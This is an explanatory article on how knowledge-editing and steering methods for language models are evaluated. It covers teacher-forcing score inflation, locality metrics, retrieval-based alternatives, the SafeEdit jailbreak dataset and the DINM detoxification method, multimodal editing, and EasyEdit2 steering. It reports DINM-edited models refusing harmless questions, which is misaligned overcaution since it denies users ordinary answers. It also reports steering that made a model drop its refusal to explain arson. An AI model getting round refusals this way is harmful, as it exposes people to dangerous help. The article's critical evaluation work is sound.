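Most of the high success rates in this field come from teacher forcing. Suppose the target is "University of Michigan" and the edited model begins its answer with "Trinity". Under teacher forcing, the tester counts one wrong token but then feeds the model "University" and asks for the next token. The model will probably produce "of", and may well produce "Michigan" after that, so a wrong answer can score two out of three. In ordinary use, nobody corrects the model's first token, because the user doesn't have the answer.

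In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how much the scoring method affects measured success. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and used EasyEdit to correct each model's wrong answers. On the chat version of Llama 2, single edits by six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average under their scoring, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring.

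Little of this gap is due to harder questions. On ZsRE, which researchers have used for years, the same change in scoring lowered the average across three models from 95.6% to 43.8%.

Yang and colleagues then removed the artificial conditions one at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. Each row in this table keeps the changes from the rows above it. "ROME" here means R-ROME, a corrected version of the method.

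| Change to the test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The edited model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

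ROME's biggest loss, nearly 23 points, came at the last step. The usual test cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would have written next. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. A lenient reader might accept that, but the answer to a question about April Fools' Day is harder to excuse. The model gave the target, "April 1st", then said that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

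How much each step appears to lower the score depends on the order of the steps. Without the task instructions, removing teacher forcing took less than two points off ROME's score, but letting the model decide when to stop halved it, from 95.4% to 47.8%. The instructions evidently helped the model finish its answer. GRACE, by contrast, lost more than half its score when instructions appeared before the question. The extra text may have moved the activation outside the stored radius.

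These results also weaken the case for FT-M as the best editor, at least for single edits. FT-M looked better than ROME on KnowEdit, but when Llama 2 had to write its own answers to ZsRE questions, ROME succeeded 74.1% of the time and FT-M 56.2%. FT-M was slightly ahead on QAEdit and CounterFact with the same model.

After 1,000 sequential edits, FT-M was well ahead of the other methods, with a mean reliability of 40.5% across three models. The other methods averaged about 2.8%, and ROME and MEMIT were at or below 0.2% on every model. The paper's text gives the mean without FT-M as 9.3%, but its table shows that this figure includes FT-M.

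However, FT-M's edits had large side effects, with locality of 20.4% on Mistral-7b, 7.2% on Llama 2 and 0.4% on Llama 3. GRACE had perfect locality throughout but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time.

Batching the edits didn't solve the problem. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits to Llama 3 at once, and FT-M did best one edit at a time, but neither reached 30%. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits, the first batch worked well initially but less well as later batches were added.

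### How did KnowEdit score its answers?

EasyEdit's developers added this stricter evaluation in March 2025, with help from Yang. The README describes it as closer to real-world requirements and calls token-level teacher forcing the "original" method. However, the KnowEdit paper says the model generated its answers with "greedy autoregressive decoding", which means it produced the most likely next token at each step, given the tokens it had already generated.

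The published numbers partly settle this. Both teams tested the chat version of Llama 2 on ZsRE, but with different selections of questions.

| Editor | KnowEdit edit success | Yang and colleagues, usual scoring | Yang and colleagues, realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 99.98 | 100.0 | 56.2 |
| MEND | 96.74 | 96.7 | 28.8 |
| ROME | 96.77 | 96.4 | 74.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.37 | 95.0 | 68.5 |

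KnowEdit's scores match the teacher-forced scores almost exactly, so they very probably don't come from complete answers that the model wrote and ended by itself. Teacher forcing is the most likely explanation. The model may instead have generated freely, with the code comparing only as many tokens as the target had, since that gives similar scores when the prompt contains no instructions. Either way, KnowEdit's edit success is best read as an upper limit on how often a user would get a good answer.

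### Editors built for long runs

According to *UltraEdit* (2025), its method can make 2 million edits while the model stays stable, runs more than seven times faster than earlier leading methods and uses less than a quarter of their GPU memory. These figures cover speed and capacity but don't measure how many of the edits worked.

In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) tested UltraEdit on Llama3-8B-Instruct with 3,000 edits from each of two datasets. The edit scores below use teacher forcing. "General ability" is the average score on five benchmarks, on which the unedited model averaged 62.11.

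| Editor and dataset | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit, CounterFact | 35.85 | 18.80 | 6.38 | 60.80 |
| UltraEdit, ZsRE | 63.45 | 56.23 | 35.21 | 60.63 |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 80.33 | 59.40 | 15.80 | 25.46 |
| AlphaEdit, ZsRE | 83.41 | 74.78 | 36.10 | 35.28 |

UltraEdit kept the model's general ability nearly intact, which supports the claim of stability, but many of its edits failed. The unedited model already scored 26.00 for reliability on ZsRE, so UltraEdit's gain there was about 37 points. AlphaEdit made more successful edits but did far more damage, although it had appeared harmless after 100 edits in the mathematics test. Jeong and colleagues compared both methods with their own, so they had no particular reason to tune either one fully.

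SimIE, which the Zhejiang group announced in October 2025, is a framework for making existing weight editors work over long runs of edits. According to the README, it restores the "strong performance" they had in ordinary editing. The README gives no scores and doesn't mention how the developers measured performance, which matters because the results from ordinary editing were inflated.

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports reliability with and without teacher forcing after editing about 3,000 facts, one by one, into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit scored 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% without it, while the paper's own editor, GLIME, scored 93.7% and 83.0%. ROME and MEMIT scored near zero in the same test. GLIME rehearses a few old edits while making each new one, and it also trains on general examples of preferred replies.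 It still answered only 18.4% of questions that required several steps of reasoning from the edited facts.

### Do locality scores detect damage?

Researchers often measure locality by comparing the edited model's answers with reference answers from a dataset. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the reference, so on the other questions the model had no correct knowledge for an edit to damage.

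Teacher forcing also hides this problem. On the questions where the model disagreed with the reference, it still got 37.6% of the tokens right. For example, after "Massachusetts", a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question.

They then varied the weight in MEMIT's formula that protects old associations, from very strong to very weak. On ZsRE, the share of questions for which the model kept the same most likely next token fell from 82.6% to 29.4%. The usual token score did not reflect this large change in behaviour, staying between 39.4 and 43.4, slightly above the unedited model's 38.5.

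Rankings were unreliable as well. When Liu and colleagues ranked ten editors by the usual locality scores on two datasets, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.10, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. As an alternative, they propose comparing the model's most likely next tokens before and after the edit:

top-k overlap = |Sₖ(before) ∩ Sₖ(after)| / k

Here Sₖ is the set of the k most likely tokens right after the question. If four of the top five tokens are still in the top five after the edit, the overlap is 80%. With this measure, the correlation between rankings rose to between 0.75 and 0.97, depending on k. The measure covers only the first token of the answer, so it can miss damage that appears later.

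KnowEdit avoids part of this criticism because it compares the edited model with the model's own earlier answers. But it checks only whether the output tokens match, so it can miss a shift in probabilities that hasn't changed the top choice. The new measure can also give a high score to an editor that fails to make most of its edits. On CounterFact, WISE had the best overlap of the ten editors, 97.7% for the top token, but only 18.0% of its edits worked.

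### Putting the fact in the prompt instead

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, argue against changing a model's weights for small updates. Their alternative, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), keeps new facts as ordinary text. A retriever finds the facts closest to the question, and the language model judges whether they are relevant. If they are, they go into the prompt. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

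In their larger benchmark, He and colleagues ran the editors through EasyEdit on two KnowEdit datasets, let the models write their own answers and had another model judge them. These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after all the ZsRE edits:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 95.85 | 97.69 | 52.38 |
| ICE | 74.79 | 72.79 | 53.78 |
| SCR | 84.40 | 75.56 | 46.41 |
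| AlphaEdit | 69.49 | 55.50 | 8.56 |
| GRACE | 60.34 | 2.69 | 3.33 |
| ROME | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

IKE and ICE have an unfair advantage here because the test gives them the right fact with every question. SCR has to find the fact, so comparing SCR with AlphaEdit is more useful. SCR scored 15 points higher than AlphaEdit on reliability and more than five times as high on questions that require working out a fact's consequences.

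The table leaves out locality because the unedited model scored only 14.26 on it, when a model that hasn't changed should score 100. He and colleagues must have compared the answers with reference answers, the practice that Liu and colleagues criticise.

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) also found an advantage for retrieval. Its method, LightEdit, puts the relevant fact in the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. In a long run of ZsRE edits on a Llama 3 model, LightEdit scored 95.4% for reliability and 99.7% for locality, compared with 91.4% and 37.9% for AlphaEdit. The developers of SCR and LightEdit each tested their own method, but the two groups are separate and their results agree.

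KnowEdit's results seemed to show the opposite, since ICE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, scored well below ROME and FT-M on edit success for every factual dataset. But those tests mostly checked short answers after single edits, where methods that change the model's weights look best. Adding facts to a prompt doesn't degrade the ones already there, although it makes the right one harder to find.

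Reasoning models may be especially hard to correct by editing their weights. He and colleagues edited one to say that the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, was Dagobert. The model began with "Dagobert? Wait, no" and, after more reasoning, answered Clovis I, which was neither the new answer nor the right one.

### A checklist for an edited model

- Ask questions in the format that users will see, let the model finish its answers, and read some of them in full.
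- Run every test on the unedited model first. Ignore any benchmark on which it scores at or below chance.
- Ask about consequences of the new fact as well as paraphrases.
- Compare unrelated answers with the model's own earlier answers, and check how far its next-token probabilities have moved.
- Make as many edits as the model will need in use, in the same order and batch size, then retest the earliest ones.
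- After the last edit, test a skill that needs a long answer, such as solving mathematics problems.
- Try the same questions on the original model with the new facts retrieved into the prompt. If that works as well, there may be no reason to edit the weights.

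## Editing unsafe replies and image models, and steering without changing weights

The Zhejiang group has also used knowledge editing to change models' replies to harmful requests and their answers about images. Its later software, EasyEdit2, instead changes a model's activations while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged.

### SafeEdit, a test set of harmful requests

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but an attack prompt can often get round this training. The prompt is text placed around the request to make the model more likely to comply. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this weakness by editing the model, and built a dataset called SafeEdit to test the edits.

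SafeEdit combines 540 harmful questions, 60 in each of nine categories, with 48 attack prompts. Each case also has a safe reply, written by GPT-4, and an unsafe one, mostly from an older OpenAI model. There are 4,050 cases for training, 2,700 for validation and 1,350 for testing. The scores are:

- **Defense success:** how often the edited model replies safely to the attack used for the edit.
- **Defense generalization:** how often it replies safely to other harmful inputs. These are the question without an attack prompt, the question with a different attack prompt, a different question with the same attack prompt, and a new question with a new attack prompt.
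- **General performance:** the fluency of its replies, its accuracy on TriviaQA and its summaries of news articles.

The group trained a classifier to judge safety and reports that it is about 97% accurate. The classifier checks only whether a reply is harmful, so a nonsensical reply can count as a successful defense.

### How DINM changes a model from one example

ROME and MEMIT look for the subject of a sentence, but an attack may run to several sentences with no clear subject. Wang and colleagues therefore designed DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), which works as follows:

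1. Run the safe and the unsafe reply to one attack through the model, and record the hidden state after every layer.
2. Choose the layer where the two states are furthest apart, that is, where ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖ is largest.
3. Freeze everything except the second matrix of that layer's MLP, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits.
4. Train that matrix for a few steps to make the safe reply more likely, while keeping the answer to one ordinary question the same.

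The training minimises c·L_edit + L_keep, where

L_edit = −log P′(safe reply | attack, S)
L_keep = KL(P′(· | q, S) ‖ P(· | q, S))

P is the original model, P′ is the model during editing, q is the ordinary question and c sets the balance between the two goals. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which KnowEdit also uses for ConvSent. S is a short instruction to answer reasonable requests correctly, and it is added to the end of every user's message.

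| Model and editor | Defense success | Defense generalization | Fluency | TriviaQA | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, unedited | 44.44 | 43.51 | 6.66 | 55.15 | 22.29 |
| FT-L | 97.70 | 74.04 | 6.44 | 55.71 | 22.42 |
| MEND | 92.88 | 62.47 | 5.80 | 55.27 | 22.39 |
| DINM | 96.02 | 86.74 | 5.28 | 53.37 | 20.22 |
| Mistral-7B, unedited | 41.33 | 47.30 | 5.34 | 51.24 | 16.43 |
| FT-L | 69.85 | 57.38 | 5.20 | 56.34 | 16.80 |
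| MEND | 88.74 | 66.12 | 4.42 | 54.78 | 17.74 |
| DINM | 95.41 | 96.84 | 4.58 | 47.53 | 13.01 |

DINM generalized best on both models but had the lowest TriviaQA and summary scores. The edited models lost some answers to needless refusals. When asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, an edited model would typically apologise and say it had no opinions.

The added instruction accounts for part of DINM's success. On the hardest test, with a new question and a new attack prompt, the instruction alone scored higher than the edit alone, with 55.33 against 52.17 on Llama 2 and 74.81 against 60.60 on Mistral. Together they scored 77.54 on Llama 2 and 93.59 on Mistral.

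When the researchers picked a layer at random, the average defense score fell from 88.59 to 80.26 on Llama 2 and from 96.55 to 67.88 on Mistral. The ordinary question did little to protect other abilities. Without it, TriviaQA accuracy rose by 1.4 points on Llama 2 and fell by 1.5 on Mistral.

Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases the "toxic regions" of a model, while ordinary safety training steers activations around them. They call this mechanism hypothetical. As evidence, they used a probe to measure a 2.72% drop in the toxicity of the edited weight matrix, and found no shift in the activations entering it. The lack of a shift isn't informative, because DINM changes nothing before that matrix.

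### Did the edited models become safer?

Two outside teams found that many of DINM's "safe" replies were useless. In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared models' replies to harmless instructions before and after editing with DINM. On a scale where 100 means identical in meaning, the replies scored 66.16 for a Mistral chat model, 13.55 for Llama 2 and 3.92 for Llama 3. Yet Llama 3's TriviaQA accuracy fell only from 64.83 to 62.98, so the general tests in SafeEdit had largely failed to detect the damage.

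ToxEdit keeps both the original and the edited matrix. It runs a classifier on the model's activations and uses the edited matrix only when the request looks harmful. ToxEdit scored about 95 or higher on harmless instructions with all three models. Without the classifier, its score on Llama 3 dropped to 6.71, which suggests the main problem is applying a safety edit to every request.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, looked for replies that repeat the same words, such as "Car. Car. Car." At one setting, DINM removed nearly all unsafe replies across six models, but Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral produced almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B avoided the problem. Stronger edits generally reduced unsafe replies but increased repetition, so Dong and colleagues count both unsafe and repetitive replies as failures.

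They then tuned the settings for each model and made ten safety edits in a row, testing all ten attacks after each edit. Failures fell steadily only on Llama 2. On Ministral the edits interfered with one another and unsafe replies increased, while Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits.

Qwen2-7B also gave the best results across languages. After DINM edits in English, its unsafe replies to 100 English attacks fell from 84 to 7, and it gave 3 unsafe replies to the Chinese versions. On most other models, English edits didn't carry over well to other languages. Even editing directly in the target language often worked poorly, especially in Bengali and Hindi.

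Later training may also weaken edits, although the evidence comes from factual edits rather than DINM. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning removed some edits, and that training all the weights removed more than LoRA and DoRA, which train small added matrices. AlphaEdit's edits were easier to remove than MEMIT's. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), GPT-2 XL lost edited facts more readily than facts from its original training. It is therefore worth repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning an edited model.

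### MMEdit and errors about images

A model that takes images as well as text can be wrong because it misread the image or because its language part drew the wrong conclusion. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MMEdit benchmark to test whether editing can correct such answers. Its two tasks are visual question answering, with 6,346 training and 2,093 test cases, and image captioning, with 2,849 and 1,000. The edits come from images on which BLIP-2, one of the two models tested, had done badly.

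MMEdit splits generalization and locality, which KnowEdit measures for text alone, into text and image versions:

- **Text generalization** uses the same image with a reworded question or instruction.
- **Image generalization** uses the same question with a new image, which Stable Diffusion generates from the original image's caption.
- **Text locality** uses unrelated questions without an image.
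- **Image locality** uses unrelated questions about other images.

These are the results for visual question answering. Reliability here requires an exact match with the target.

| Editor | BLIP-2: reliability | Text locality | Image locality | MiniGPT-4: reliability | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, vision part | 60.56 | 100.00 | 8.47 | 36.30 | 100.00 | 9.29 |
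| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 57.66 | 21.67 | 3.06 | 0.10 | 72.60 | 15.75 |
| IKE | 99.71 | 48.79 | 2.53 | 100.00 | 50.30 | 3.67 |
| SERAC | 99.90 | 100.00 | 2.91 | 99.90 | 99.90 | 5.52 |
| MEND | 98.51 | 99.94 | 96.65 | 96.20 | 98.23 | 81.08 |

SERAC left text-only answers almost unchanged but changed nearly all answers about unrelated images, which shows why image locality needs its own score. MEND did far better on image locality, but its reliability fell on captioning, to 80.00 with BLIP-2 and 80.80 with MiniGPT-4.

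The fine-tuning results also show that token accuracy can greatly overstate how many answers are correct. After its last language layer was fine-tuned, MiniGPT-4 got 70.08% of the answer tokens right but only 0.10% of the whole answers. Image generalization was usually weaker than text generalization.

### Why a language edit may not fix an error of vision

In BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a connecting module passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Suppose the encoder represents a barrier much like a ladder. Editing the language model can make it answer "barrier" for a picture of a barrier, but the encoder will still represent the two objects similarly. The model may then also answer "barrier" for a picture of a ladder.

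Editing the vision module is harder than editing the language model. On BLIP-2, MEND reached 99.4% reliability in the language model but only 65.2% in the vision module. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because a change near the end of the language model acts directly on the output, while a change to the vision module affects only what the language model receives.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that edited models often ignore the image. In the paper's example, an edit makes the model answer "black" to a question about the colour of a boy's shoes. The edited model still answers "black" when the picture shows yellow shoes or when there is no picture.

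They retested editors on MMEdit's question-answering data and on a second dataset, using mismatched images, missing images and similar image–question pairs. MEND and SERAC scored 0.99 out of 1 on most of the usual measures, but SERAC scored below 0.3 without an image, below 0.2 on similar pairs and below 0.1 with mismatched images. MEND scored about 0.3 on similar pairs. They also found that, in the model's last layers, image tokens contributed less to the answer after a MEND edit.

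The new scores also have a weakness, because they count any answer except the edit's target as correct. A nonsense answer passes, but "black" fails even if the boy in a similar picture is wearing black shoes. The scores are good at detecting a model that keeps repeating the edited answer, but they don't show whether it can still read images accurately.

Han and colleagues reduced the problem by adding such image–question pairs to MEND's training, which raised the new scores to between 0.6 and 0.7. Editing the vision encoder also improved locality but cut edit success and generalization by more than 20%.

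### How EasyEdit2 steers a model

EasyEdit2, which the group released in April 2025, is for cases where someone wants to adjust a general tendency, such as tone, and be able to turn the change off. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EasyEdit2*, describe it as a framework for steering. Its main method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), starts with pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as a cheerful and a gloomy answer to the same question. It records the activations for both at a chosen layer and averages the differences:

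v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the activation for the wanted behaviour, h⁻ is the activation for its opposite and N is the number of pairs. The result, v, is the steering vector. When the model runs, the software adds it to the activation h at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength. Suppose two pairs give differences of (2, 0) and (2, 2), so v is (2, 1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1.5). Setting α to zero restores the original model, and a negative α pushes towards the opposite behaviour.

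EasyEdit2 separates making vectors from using them. The vector generator computes a vector and can save it to disk. The vector applier loads one or more vectors, attaches them to the model and can also add a prompt. A user can therefore try a vector at several strengths without recomputing it, take a ready-made vector from the supplied library, or merge vectors for different behaviours.

Besides CAA, the framework includes:

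- **Prompt steering**, with instructions written by the user or generated automatically.
- **LM-Steer**, which trains a small linear change to the output embeddings.
- **SAE feature steering**, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The user picks a feature and steers with it.
- **STA** (Steering Target Atoms), which uses a sparse autoencoder to refine a CAA vector.
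- **RePS**, which trains a vector on preferred and rejected answers. The developers added it in July 2025, according to the EasyEdit README.

The 2025 paper left methods that alter the choice of each next word for later.

### What the steering tests found

Xu and colleagues tested four methods on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. "Safety" is the percentage of continuations that an automatic scorer rated below 0.5 for toxicity, across 1,200 prompts. "Positive" is the percentage of replies with positive sentiment. Fluency scores are in brackets.

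| Method | Gemma: safety | Gemma: positive | Qwen: safety | Qwen: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.29 (4.62) | 59.38 (4.90) | 58.38 (4.71) | 55.54 (5.03) |
| CAA | 64.72 (4.66) | 72.76 (4.95) | 66.88 (4.37) | 66.32 (5.05) |
| STA | 63.55 (4.67) | 72.78 (4.95) | – | – |
| LM-Steer | 63.80 (4.42) | 60.38 (4.15) | 73.47 (4.43) | 59.38 (3.32) |
| Automatic prompt | 58.96 (4.48) | 66.96 (4.02) | 60.13 (4.68) | 62.16 (4.14) |

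CAA was the most dependable method. It improved every score by 6 to 13 points and lost fluency only on Qwen's safety test. LM-Steer had the best safety result, on Qwen, but about a quarter of its continuations were still toxic. On Qwen's sentiment test, it gained less than four points and its fluency fell by a third.

These tests don't support all of the paper's claims. The abstract says that users can steer a model with a single example, but the training data for each test had 2,000 examples. The safety test used prompts that tend to lead to toxic text, while SafeEdit uses attack prompts, so their results aren't comparable.

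The paper's demonstrations show some of the risks. In one, a model that had refused to explain how to commit arson offered to help after steering. In another, the developers used steering to shorten a model's reasoning about whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger. The original model correctly chose 9.8, but the steered model's reply was only that "the integers are equal".

### Steering compared with weight editing

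Steering is easier to undo than a ROME edit, because removing the vector restores the original model exactly. GRACE, SERAC and IKE share this advantage.

Weight editing is usually more precise than steering for changing a single fact, such as the name of a president. ROME's update depends on the subject, whereas a basic steering vector pushes every input in the same direction, which suits changes to tone or style better. The steering strength, α, is adjustable, but Xu and colleagues warn that a larger α doesn't always produce more of the behaviour and can make the model unstable.

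Steering has slightly more overhead at run time than a ROME edit. Adding a vector takes very little computation compared with the rest of a layer, but the software has to stay attached to the model and needs access to its activations. Steering by prompt works without that access but makes every request longer. DINM edits weights, but the instruction it adds also makes every request longer.

### SteerEval and the limits of control

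A vector that makes a model more enthusiastic won't necessarily make it use a particular word. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* with SteerEval, a benchmark from the Zhejiang group and Alibaba that covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broadest level asks for an enthusiastic reply, the middle level asks for celebratory emphasis, and the most specific requires the word "hooray".

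The benchmark has 72 such goals and 7,560 samples. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 4 for the wanted behaviour, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of these three scores for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, averaged over the three domains. (The level averages in the paper's own text are somewhat lower and don't match its full results.)

| Method | Broad goal | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
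|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Like CAA, DiffMean builds its vector from average differences between contrasting examples. It matched prompting on broad goals but had almost no effect on exact wording. RePS did better on Gemma, but its average for exact wording was only about 1.0 on the Qwen and Llama models. A plain instruction is simpler and more reliable for getting a required word or format.

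Making the vector stronger by raising α didn't solve this. It tended to increase the wanted behaviour at first, but past a certain point the model followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently. When the target was exact wording, the reply often still lacked it even after the rest had got worse.

Prompting did much better in SteerEval than in the EasyEdit2 tests. One possible reason is that SteerEval used models trained to follow instructions, while the EasyEdit2 paper lists Gemma and Qwen without the "Instruct" label. The tasks and prompts also differed.

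SteerEval tests one goal at a time in single replies, and it doesn't cover safety. *RealControlBench* (2026) extends testing to safety and to agents that act over several turns. In its reasoning tasks, gains on familiar problems didn't consistently carry over to new kinds of problem.
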